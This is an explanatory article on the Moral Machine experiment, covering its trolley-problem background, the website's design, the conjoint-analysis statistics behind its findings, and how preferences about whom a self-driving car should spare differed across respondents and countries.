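# The Moral Machine experiment: asking millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare

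## The trolley problem, self-driving cars and the start of the Moral Machine

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors looked at drawings of a self-driving car with failed brakes and decided which of two groups it should spare, knowing that the other group would die. The site drew far more people than the researchers had planned for. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, analysed 40 million of these decisions, made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since disputed how much such answers should count when governments and manufacturers decide how a machine ought to behave.

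### From the tram to the car

The dilemmas on the site come from a thought experiment in moral philosophy. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. The judge also trades one life for five, but his act seems clearly wrong, and Foot wanted to know why the cases differ. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the puzzle the trolley problem in 1976 and added further cases. In the most famous pair, a bystander can save the five by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley in one case, and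 by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path in the other. Most people approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man.

Both philosophers stripped the cases of complications to test general principles against people's judgements, not to give practical advice. Psychologists later used the same cases to study how people actually arrive at moral judgements, a different question that a survey can answer.

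Self-driving cars seemed to give the thought experiment a practical use. A human driver in a sudden emergency acts on impulse, and nobody expects them to have decided beforehand whom to hit, but a car's software is written or trained long before the crash. According to Awad's master's thesis at MIT, *Moral Machine* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall both argued along these lines. Each described no-win crashes modelled on the trolley cases and answered the objection that such crashes would hardly ever happen. Goodall later treated the problem as one of risk management, in which the car faces uncertain outcomes and has to spread the danger among the people around it.

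In the standard car version, a self-driving car with a brake failure is about to run over five pedestrians, and it can avoid them only by swerving into a barrier and killing its one passenger. A crash like this, in which every option harms someone, is called a dilemma situation. Foot's tram driver was in no danger, but the car's passenger may die and may also be the person who decided to buy the car, a difference that turned out to matter a good deal.

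### The surveys behind the website

That buyer was the subject of *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in June 2016. Jean-François Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics, Azim Shariff was a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and Iyad Rahwan led the MIT side of the work. Between June and November 2015 they ran six online surveys with samples of 182 to 451 people. They recruited the respondents, all of whom lived in the United States, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Every survey ended with an easy question about the traffic scene, and the researchers excluded people who got it wrong, typically a tenth of the sample.

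In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how a car should work on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it was about as high as in the first survey.

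The third survey asked people to imagine riding in the car with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, respondents on average rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale. But on a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice the respondent and the relative to reduce the number of deaths.

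A fourth survey found the same split by another method. Respondents divided 100 points among several types of car software three times, based on how moral each type was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. Software that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for how likely they were to buy it.

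Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave it to the others. The standard remedy is for government to make cooperation compulsory, and the last two surveys asked what people would think of that. Agreement with legally enforced sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Respondents' median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government regulated its software in this way, against 59 if it did not. The researchers concluded that if the rule that saves the most lives in a crash puts buyers off, it could delay a technology that prevents crashes, and more people could die because of the delay than the rule would save.

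These figures come from hypothetical questions put to Americans who do small paid tasks online, at a time when hardly any of them could have bought such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap in buying intentions reflected early public feeling about a new issue and might not last. Their scenarios also left out most of what people might care about. They varied the number of people and who was in the car, but did not specify whether the pedestrians were old or young or had crossed on a red light.

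### Building the website

The website was a follow-up to the *Science* paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who came up with it in a bakery near the main MIT building about six months before the launch, according to Awad and Dsouza's *Inside the Moral Machine*. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, of Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group at the Media Lab, designed and built it. Ars Electronica, the Austrian arts organisation, also credits Paiju Chang with development and names the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund as a supporter.

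An ordinary survey can test whether people would rather save many than few, or the young than the old. Awad and colleagues wanted to test nine such preferences at once, which combine into millions of possible scenes. They also wanted to compare countries, and recruiting a representative sample in each of a couple of hundred countries would have been close to impossible. They needed a very large number of volunteers, so they built a website that people would enjoy and pass on. Awad wrote in his thesis that the experience should be short, easy to enter and visually engaging, and that it should hold up a "personality mirror" to the user. The builders modelled the site on personality quizzes.

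The main part of the site was the Judge mode, which supplied all the data for the *Nature* article. Each screen showed two drawings of the same crash, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor clicked on one. The software filled each group with one to five characters, drawn at random, within limits, from a cast of twenty that included a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they deliberately left out any option to slow down and stop safely, because a fully satisfying way out would have let people avoid the hard choice.

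After 13 dilemmas, visitors reached a results page that showed which character they had spared most often, which they had sacrificed most often, and how much weight they had given each of the nine preferences compared with the average of other users. Buttons let them share the page on social networks. The page was a good way to attract people, but it made the data slightly less clean, because anyone who played a second session had already seen how others answered.

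The Moral Machine had three other modes besides the Judge mode. In the Design mode, visitors created their own crash scenarios, and in the Browse mode they could look through other people's, "like" them and argue about them in a forum. Awad and his colleagues later added a Classic mode, which presented three versions of the original trolley problem, without self-driving cars.

The site opened on 23 June 2016, the day the *Science* paper came out, and its builders thought of it only as a companion to that paper. It crashed after thirty minutes. Awad and Dsouza were on their way to a conference in Chicago and began repairs in the taxi from the airport. Once the site was stable, traffic arrived in waves. The largest came in early October 2016, when users of the discussion site Reddit twice voted it onto the front page. YouTube celebrities filmed themselves playing, and the site also spread through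 Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK.

Meanwhile, in October 2016, the team added an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, and political and religious views. It also asked how strongly people believed their decisions would be used to program self-driving cars, so the team evidently knew that some visitors might think so. Between November 2016 and March 2017 the team released the site in nine more languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Visitors had made about 30 million decisions by May 2017. By November, four million people had visited, three million had finished the task, and they had made 37 million decisions between them, Awad told a seminar (Knight Science Journalism, 2017). Just over half a million had also answered the survey.

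### What kind of question it was

Elicitation means getting people to state or reveal their preferences or judgements so that others can use them. An opinion poll uses a questionnaire, while a citizens' panel asks for people's judgements after they have spent several days hearing experts and debating. Shallow elicitation takes little time per person and offers no briefing, discussion or chance to give reasons.

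The Judge mode fits that definition closely. A visitor saw 13 picture dilemmas, answered each with one click, and could read a written description of the scene only by pressing a button. The site gave no information about how traffic law treats such cases or what a car's sensors can detect. The Browse mode had a place for discussion, but a visitor could complete a session without opening it, and the analysis in *Nature* used nothing written there. Awad and colleagues note that respondents could weigh all nine features against each other or adopt a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on, but a single click does not show which they did.

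In an interview six years after the launch, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad said that he and his colleagues would have liked to know as much as possible about the participants, but they limited the questions and kept text to a minimum to reach more people. By the time of the interview, more than eight million people had played.

### What the answers were for

The stated purpose in the *Nature* article is to gauge social expectations about how self-driving cars should resolve moral dilemmas. Awad and Dsouza write that they hoped to start a conversation among the public, industry, legislators and philosophers, and that they neither prescribed using the data to train real cars nor wanted to replace moral philosophy. Many headlines instead announced that MIT was crowdsourcing the morals of self-driving cars, as if the most popular answers would go straight into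 the software.

The reason for measuring expectations goes back to the six surveys of 2015. If people refuse to buy cars whose rules they dislike, or refuse to tolerate them on the road, then even a rule that every ethicist agreed on would achieve little. Awad and colleagues add in their 2020 article that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle the ethical trade-offs. Experts who know the public's preferences can follow them, use them to break a tie among themselves, or overrule them and prepare to explain why. This modest claim can hold even if the public's preferences are morally mistaken, but it depends on measuring them well.

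The authors did not always write so modestly. The accepted manuscript of the *Nature* article was subtitled "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics", which the published version dropped. Near the end, they write of a chance to decide as a community what is right and wrong, and then to make sure that machines unerringly follow those preferences. Passages like that made the headlines easier to write, although they also say that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word on what society prefers.

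Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving began meeting in September 2016, about three months after the Moral Machine website opened, and delivered its report in June 2017. One of its rules banned choosing victims by personal features such as age. The commission could not have been accepting or rejecting the published results, because the *Nature* article appeared sixteen months later, in October 2018. At most, the preliminary tallies in Awad's thesis of May 2017 were in print before the commission reported, and he asked readers to take those only "for inspiration". Awad and colleagues later compared their findings with the German rules.

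## How the dilemmas were built and the answers turned into numbers

Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures to choose an outcome, and the researchers inferred from millions of clicks how much each feature of a scene, such as the characters' ages, had affected the choice. The results are stated preferences, meaning they are inferred from answers about hypothetical cases and not from real conduct. An optional survey let people rate directly, on sliders, how much each of the nine preferences mattered to them, but Awad and colleagues left those ratings out of their analysis.

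Between the site's opening and 20 December 2017, 2.3 million users made 39.61 million decisions and completed 2.86 million full sessions, so some users played more than once. The team discarded 33,838 decisions that took longer than 30 minutes. It chose this limit arbitrarily after collecting the data, but reports that a longer or shorter one would have made no material difference.

### How the software drew a scene

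The twenty characters were a man and a woman, an elderly man and woman, a boy and a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a large man and woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In 12 of the 13 dilemmas in a session, the two groups differed in one chosen respect, with two dilemmas for each of six dimensions. This avoided the jumbled scenes that unconstrained draws would mostly have produced, such as a cat and two doctors facing a boy and a criminal.

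| Dimension | Who faced whom | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Dogs and cats against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Number | A group against an identical group with one to four characters added | 1,168,629 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Children against adults, adults against the elderly, or children against the elderly | 461 |
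| Fitness | Large people against average ones, average people against athletes, or large people against athletes | 461 |
| Social status | Homeless people and criminals, an ordinary man or woman, and executives, doctors and pregnant women, always a lower rank against a higher one | 58,547 |

Awad and colleagues describe the procedure for age in the supplement to their *Nature* article. The software first drew a number from one to five, say three. It then drew three times from a list of six pairs: boy and man, girl and woman, man and elderly man, woman and elderly woman, boy and elderly man, girl and elderly woman. The younger member of each pair went into one group and the older member into the other. "Young" in the results therefore means "younger". Two men facing two elderly men counted as an age dilemma, and an adult man could appear on both sides of the same scene. The article's chart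 simplifies what people saw by setting "sparing the young" against "sparing the elderly".

In scenes testing the number of characters, the software drew the added characters from the whole cast, including pets, so the larger group might have only an extra criminal or cat. The team labeled social status "social value" in the supplement, and explained in a note that the term meant how people commonly see these characters and did not endorse ranking anyone. To get a cleaner comparison, the team excluded every status scene containing a criminal, a doctor or a pregnant woman from the analysis. Keeping those scenes gave an effect of similar size.

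In each of these dilemmas the software also randomised three features of the situation. The first was which group would die if the car stayed on course. The second was whether both groups were pedestrians or one was riding in the car, in which case a concrete barrier stood in one of the car's two paths. Passengers never faced other passengers, because that would have required a second car. The third was whether there were pedestrian signals. When there were, and both groups were pedestrians, one crossed on green and the other on red. A single group of pedestrians could have either light. Later debates about the results often separate personal features of the people at risk, such as age, gender, fitness or social status, from structural features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk or whether the car must swerve.

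These additions multiply the number of possible scenes by 18, because there are two ways to assign staying and swerving, three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three states of the signals. The six dimensions yield 1,421,927 distinct pairs of groups, and so 25,594,686 scenes, which is the article's figure of 26 million before rounding. More than four fifths of them belong to the number dimension. Age has only 8,298 scenes, yet it took up two dilemmas in every session, just as number did. With about six million decisions on each dimension, an average age scene would have collected some 700 answers, while most number scenes would have collected none. There were too few answers to measure public opinion on every scene separately, so the analysis had to average across scenes.

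The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random, with one to five characters on each side. It let the team estimate how people treated characters who had no dimension of their own, such as the baby in the stroller. They took the random dilemmas with a single character on one side and compared how often that character was spared with how often a lone adult man or woman was. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, for example, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat.

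### From clicks to a measured preference

The team analysed the answers with conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies several features at once at random and estimates how much each one affects the choice. Political scientists use it to study voters. They show people pairs of invented candidates who differ in age, sex, education and income, ask which one they would vote for, and repeat the task several times. Because the features are combined at random, a difference in how often people choose older and younger candidates can be attributed to age.

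The quantity the team calculated is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). For the Moral Machine it is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one of the group's features changes, averaged over all the other features. In simple form, for age:

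AMCE = P(people spare a group, given that it is the younger one) − P(people spare a group, given that it is the older one)

The averaging appears when the formula is written out in full:

AMCE = Σ [P(spare | younger, t) − P(spare | older, t)] × p(t)

Here *t* is one combination of everything else in the scene, such as who is in the car, which way the car is heading and what the signals show, and *p(t)* is the weight of that combination. The formula multiplies the gap between younger and older groups within each combination by that combination's weight, then adds up the results. The experiment's designers set the weights, which don't reflect how often such situations arise on real roads.

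Each decision becomes two rows in a table, one for each group, with a 1 if the respondent spared the group and a 0 if not. A simple linear regression of that column on a feature gives the AMCE, which is the difference between the averages for the feature's two values. The two rows from one decision always contain one 1 and one 0, and one person's decisions tend to be similar, so the team grouped the rows by respondent when computing margins of error instead of treating them as independent.

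Passengers cannot cross on red, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have mixed the effect of riding in the car with the effect of obeying the law. The team therefore measured the preference for pedestrians over passengers using only scenes that set one against the other and had no signals. It measured the preference for people who cross legally using only scenes with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and one on red. The software had also shown scenes without signals more often than scenes with them, so the team gave the rarer kinds more weight.

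The AMCE for age was 0.49. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses the Moral Machine data to test language models, correctly describes this as a gap of 49 percentage points. It does not mean that 49% of people favour the young, or that a young group's chances were 49% better. Every age dilemma had one younger and one older group, and the respondent had to spare exactly one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Since they differ by 0.49, people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, or nearly three to one. In general, the favoured side's share is (1 + AMCE) / 2. The preference for staying on course over swerving had an AMCE of only 0.06, or 53% against 47%.

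The same arithmetic helps with country figures. The project's public data file gives each country's raw AMCEs, while its web portal shows scores rescaled to compare countries with one another. Japan had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group of the 130 countries in the file, and a relative score makes that look like indifference or even a preference for the smaller group. But its raw AMCE was 0.374, so Japanese respondents still spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

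### The assumptions and how the team tested them

The simple difference in averages is a valid estimate only under three assumptions, which Awad and colleagues took over from Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto.

The analysis assumes that people's answers to a dilemma don't depend on the dilemmas they saw before it. This could easily be false, since someone who has just chosen to run over two elderly men might feel obliged to even things up in the next scene. The software shuffled the order of the 13 dilemmas in a session, so the team could calculate all nine AMCEs separately for each position. The estimates were very similar at every position, and any differences were small and didn't change the direction of an effect.

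Because the results page could sway people who played again, the team repeated the analysis using only each user's first completed session. They then repeated it using only the sessions after which people filled in the survey. The nine preferences had the same directions and the same order of size in all three datasets.

An outcome's position on the screen must not affect the choice either. The software placed the two outcomes left and right at random, and the team compared the estimates from the two sides. Phones showed one outcome at a time, so for those the team compared estimates from the outcome that appeared first with estimates from the one behind it. The estimates again differed little.

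The remaining assumption is that the features were assigned at random. The software should have ensured this, but an unnoticed programming fault could have skewed the proportions. To check, the team weighted the data once by the proportions it had designed and once by those it found in the data, and got nearly the same effects. The assumption also requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing, but the Moral Machine's gender dilemmas never set one all-male group against another. *ConjointNet* (2025), a machine-learning paper that uses the data as a benchmark, points out that the experiment did not follow the fully randomised design that conjoint analysis requires.

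Awad and colleagues address part of this problem. Their method still gives an unbiased estimate if a feature is random once certain other features are held fixed, so they compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without signals. They argue that leaving out pairs of like groups does not bias the estimate but limits it to the kinds of scenes people saw. That is right as far as it goes, but the restriction affects the reported numbers more than a reader of the main article would guess.

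Two further checks concerned the drawings. Some users pressed a button for a written description, while others relied on the icons, which might have been hard to recognise. The effects were larger among those who read the description, and the team concluded that its published estimates were, if anything, too low. That is plausible, but people chose whether to press the button, and those who did may have been more careful or more consistent than the rest. The other check compared desktop computers with phones, where the drawings were smaller. Some effects changed in size, but none changed direction.

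These checks make it very likely that the AMCEs describe the clicks correctly. With so many decisions, the standard error for age is 0.0008, so chance variation hardly matters. But the checks used only clicks from visitors to the site, so we can't tell from them whether other people would have clicked the same way.

### How the pairing rules set the size of an effect

Late in the project, the team added a small share of dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, such as young against young or men against men, for every dimension except number. They left these out of the main results. According to the supplement, including them with equal weight would have cut the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and social status by about half.

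For example, suppose that half of all age dilemmas set a younger group against an older one and the other half set two groups of the same age against each other. In the first half, people spare the younger group 74.5% of the time, as before. When both groups are young, people must spare one and sacrifice the other, so young groups survive 50% of the time whatever people think about age. Overall, a young group now survives 62.25% of the time. An old group survives 25.5% of the time against a younger one and 50% against another old group, or 37.75% overall. The AMCE is the difference, 0.245, which is half of 0.49 even though people's preferences are the same.

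The other effects would not shrink. The effect of number would stay the same, since a larger group would still always face a smaller one. The effects of swerving, riding in the car and crossing legally would grow, because only these could decide between two groups of the same kind. Awad and colleagues say they left the new dilemmas out because these uneven changes would have made the comparison between the nine preferences unfair. But the published comparison also depends on a design choice. For instance, the claim that people care more about age than about the law holds for a set of scenes in which the two groups always differed in age whenever a dilemma tested age.

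The rule also makes it hard to compare the Moral Machine's results with those of other conjoint studies. In a typical election experiment, the software draws the two candidates independently, so a woman sometimes runs against a man and sometimes against another woman. Same-gender contests pull the AMCE for gender towards zero, so an effect of 0.10 in such an experiment could reflect the same strength of preference as an effect of 0.20 in the Moral Machine.

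Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, bases a general objection on effects of this sort. He argues that researchers use conjoint experiments for two purposes: to find out how a feature changes a candidate's chances, and to describe what people prefer. He considers the AMCE suitable for the first but not the second, because it mixes preferences with unrelated "compositional effects", and he proposes another measure, the average component preference. The Moral Machine largely avoids this problem because its main data never pair like with like, which would have diluted the five effects. The 74.5% for age is therefore a fair description of how often people chose the younger group when they had to choose.

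### Whether a positive number means a majority

An AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, here meaning how regularly a feature decides a person's choice. It therefore does not show by itself that most people favour the young.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 respondents, 60 care mainly about the signals and who is in the car. They use age only as a weak tie-breaker and spare the younger group 55% of the time. The other 40 always spare the older group. Overall, respondents spare the younger group in 0.6 × 55% = 33% of cases and the older group in 67%, so the AMCE for youth is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.34. A researcher would be wrong to read this as the majority's preference, since 60 of the 100 respondents lean toward sparing the younger group.

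The same AMCE can also fit very different populations. The figure of 0.49 would result if everyone spared the younger group 74.5% of the time, if 49% of people always spared the younger group and the rest tossed a coin, or if about three quarters always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. A government that wanted to know how much opposition a rule would meet would need to know which of these was true.

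The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik pressed this objection in a 2022 paper on what conjoint experiments can reveal about voters. They showed that the AMCE behaves like a Borda count, a voting system in which people rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below. A voter who ranks every woman below every man takes many points from female candidates, while a voter who prefers women only when all else is equal adds just a few. A minority with strong views can therefore give the AMCE the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Abramson and his colleagues concluded that the AMCE is of little use for the questions political scientists usually ask. The warning is now common in applied work. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment on recruitment, reports AMCEs and states that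 they are not majority preferences.

The inventors of the AMCE and a colleague defended it, mainly by arguing that it equals a feature's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, as long as the candidates and voters in the experiment resemble those in the election. They say this holds however preferences are distributed. They also think the measure should reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Most voters are right-handed and might, all else equal, prefer a right-handed candidate, but hardly anyone would let it decide their vote. The AMCE for handedness would therefore be close to zero, although a count of majorities would make it look important. They add that any average has the property their critics complain of. A drug that saves a few lives and gives many people a mild headache can have a good average effect on health even though most patients are slightly worse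 off.

Both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which question matters. Applied to the Moral Machine, the defence interprets the 0.49 to mean that if all the visitors voted on an age dilemma drawn at random from the site's collection, the younger group would get 74.5% of the votes on average. That may not be what a policymaker needs. The handedness argument works because elections present bundles of features, but a legislator deciding whether cars may take age into account at all is not choosing between bundles. The word "intensity" can also mislead, because the figure does not measure how deeply people feel. Someone who always spares the old out of conviction and someone who does it to get through 13 pictures quickly have the same influence on the figure.

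The researchers also cannot use the individual answers to count how many people hold each preference. A complete session contained only two age dilemmas, and two answers cannot distinguish a person who spares the young 55% of the time from one who does so 45% of the time. The researchers did calculate separate AMCEs for groups such as men and women, or older and younger respondents. This guards against a problem that *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes, where a feature attracts some respondents and repels others, so the effects cancel out in the average. In a well-known experiment on immigration, the average results suggested that an applicant's country of origin made little difference, yet strongly ethnocentric respondents may well have preferred some countries to others. But splitting the sample by sex or income reveals such opposing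 preferences only if they vary with sex or income.

Averaging over scenes hides differences, as averaging over people does. Someone may favour a child over an adult except when the child crosses on red, and a single number for age combines the two cases. Awad and colleagues looked at some pairs of features, for instance by calculating the effects separately for passengers and pedestrians, but these are a small part of the interactions the data could contain. According to *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a straightforward coding of the scenes yields more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions, and the design allows interactions among as many as forty elements.

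For the largest effects, though, a majority is very unlikely to hold the opposite preference. Suppose everybody answers equally often and no more than half of the respondents lean towards the young. Even if that half spared the younger group every time, the others would spare it at most 50% of the time, so the overall share could not exceed 75%, which corresponds to an AMCE of 0.5. An AMCE above 0.5 therefore guarantees a majority in this design. The figure for age, 0.49, falls just short, but a majority could lean the other way only if nearly half of all visitors always spared the young and the rest spared them almost exactly half the time, which is very implausible.

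A small effect doesn't show that most visitors shared the preference. The 0.06 for staying on course could arise if everyone leaned very slightly towards doing nothing, but also if a fifth of visitors always let the car go straight on while the other four fifths chose to swerve in about 59 cases out of 100.

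## What people chose, and how countries differed

Visitors to the Moral Machine most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, followed by larger groups over smaller ones and younger people over older ones. The effect for age was 0.49. Next, in order, came preferences for people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fitter people, and women and girls. Visitors only slightly preferred pedestrians over passengers, and the weakest of the nine preferences was for staying on course, at 0.06.

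The chart in *Nature* has no numbers beside most of its bars, but Awad and colleagues plot the AMCEs of 130 countries in their supplement, and the scales of those plots roughly show how large each preference was. The last column of the table converts each AMCE into the share of dilemmas in which people spared the favoured side.

| Preference, strongest first | Approximate range of AMCEs across countries | Share of choices for the favoured side |
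|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.3 to 0.6 | 65 to 80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63% |
| Female over male | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50 to 60% |
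| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.1 | 50 to 55% |

The ends of these ranges probably owe something to chance, since the smallest national samples had barely more than 100 respondents.

The preference for sparing the larger group grew with the difference in size. When one group had two extra characters, the preference was about as strong as the average across all size differences.

Awad and colleagues call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers must consider. They expect some to be much more controversial among ethicists than others. Hardly anyone objects to putting people before pets, but the preference for the young clashes with the German rule against distinguishing by personal features. Awad and colleagues also wrote in the accepted manuscript, but not in the published article, that the preferences for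 pedestrians and for staying on course seemed too weak to be fully relevant to policy.

### Which characters people spared

The random thirteenth dilemma also gave a ranking of single characters, from most to least spared: baby in a stroller, girl, boy, pregnant woman, male doctor, female doctor, female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive, large woman, large man, homeless person, elderly man, elderly woman, dog, criminal, cat.

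The girl and the cat, near opposite ends of the list, were each only about 15 points from the lone adult. These gaps seem small beside the effects in the table, but a lone character in a random scene often faced a larger group, and group size probably decided many of those choices. Despite the general preference for female characters, people spared the male doctor slightly more often than the female doctor, and the elderly man more often than the elderly woman.

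The ranking of the criminal below the dog drew the most criticism. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall said that people "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". The ranking supports him only indirectly, because it comes from scenes in which the dog and the criminal each faced random groups, not each other. In those scenes, people let the criminal die somewhat more often than the dog.

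### How much the respondents' own traits mattered

Awad and colleagues had survey answers from 492,921 users on age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. For each of the nine preferences, they ran a regression that included all six traits, so that a difference between men and women, for example, would not simply reflect a difference in their ages. Every coefficient was below 0.1. The largest were for sex and religiosity. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters (0.06), and more religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over pets (0.09 for each standard deviation of religiosity).

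The units of these figures are doubtful. The published article gives the difference between men and women as 0.06%, and the accepted manuscript gives it as 0.06 percentage points. Both look like mistakes, because these respondents judged roughly a million gender dilemmas, and even a sample that large could not distinguish so small a gap from sampling error. Since the regression predicts an outcome coded 0 or 1, a coefficient of 0.06 more likely means six percentage points. That would be a gap of 12 points in the AMCE, which is not trivial for a preference whose AMCE ranged from about 0 to 0.3 across countries.

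The direction of the preferences is better established. The researchers compared opposite ends of each trait, such as the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents, or people earning under $10,000 a year and people earning over $80,000. All nine AMCEs had the same sign in every group. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. Awad and colleagues concluded that such variations are theoretically important but not essential information for policymakers. They also warn that the survey always came after the dilemmas, so the 13 choices may have influenced what people reported about their politics and religion.

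### Sorting 130 countries into three clusters

The site located visitors by their internet address, and the team calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. To compare preferences of very different sizes, the team converted each AMCE into a standard score:

z = (country's AMCE − average AMCE of all 130 countries) / standard deviation across the countries

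A z-score of −1 for sparing the young means that a country's preference for doing so was one standard deviation weaker than the average, not that people there preferred to spare the old.

Each country's nine z-scores place it at a point in nine-dimensional space, and the distance between two points measures how differently the two populations chose. The team grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every country in its own cluster. Each step merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters (Ward's method), until only one cluster remains. The resulting tree has three main branches near the top, which the team named Western, Eastern and Southern.

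The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with one branch for Scandinavia and another for the Commonwealth. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties. The names fit only loosely, since Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar are in the same sub-branch as the United States, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia share one with France, and Turkey and the Philippines share one with most of Latin America.

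Countries in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status than the other clusters did, while Southern countries had a much stronger one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing female and fit characters. Western countries leaned more towards letting the car stay on course. The clusters hardly differed in how strongly they preferred to spare pedestrians and people who crossed legally.

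To check whether the clusters made cultural sense, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine branches and compared them with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their branch. When branches and cultural groups were paired one to one, 54% of countries matched. Both figures were far higher than in any of 1,000 random groupings. In case the language of the site had produced the groups, the team also repeated the clustering using only answers given without opening the written description. The clusters stayed much the same, with some changes among the countries linked to France. In the original clustering, Spain was already beside Portugal in the Western cluster, far from Spanish-speaking America.

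The number of clusters, three, and the borders between them depend partly on the method. Awad and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms and scored them on how compact and well separated the resulting clusters were. They chose Ward's method because it did well over a wide range of cluster numbers, although for small numbers another algorithm beat it on each of the two scores. Standardising also gives all nine preferences equal weight in the distances between countries. Differences in the preference for staying on course, where every country was close to indifferent, therefore count as much as differences in the preference for humans over pets, where the AMCEs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

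### What went together with the differences

The team next tested whether countries' preferences were related to existing measures of their economies, institutions and cultures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings of countries agree perfectly and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Country indicator | Moral Machine measure | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
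| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Wealth (GDP per person) | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality (Gini coefficient) | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing female characters | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from US preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

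Awad and colleagues suggest a reason for each of these associations. Individualistic cultures stress the value of each person, so the number of people saved should matter more there, while collectivistic cultures stress respect for older members of the community. People who live with weak institutions see rules broken without punishment and may judge a pedestrian who crosses on a red light less harshly. The association with inequality could mean that daily contact with inequality shapes moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms affect both a country's income distribution and its people's choices on the site. In their supplement, the researchers add that high-status people may be overrepresented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries, and may have been sparing people like themselves.

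The gender indicator combines the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which falls where parents abort or kill girls, with women's life expectancy relative to men's. In countries where women fared better on this indicator, respondents were more willing to sacrifice men to save women. People nearly everywhere favoured female characters, so the more gender-equal countries treated men and women less equally in the game, as Scientific American pointed out.

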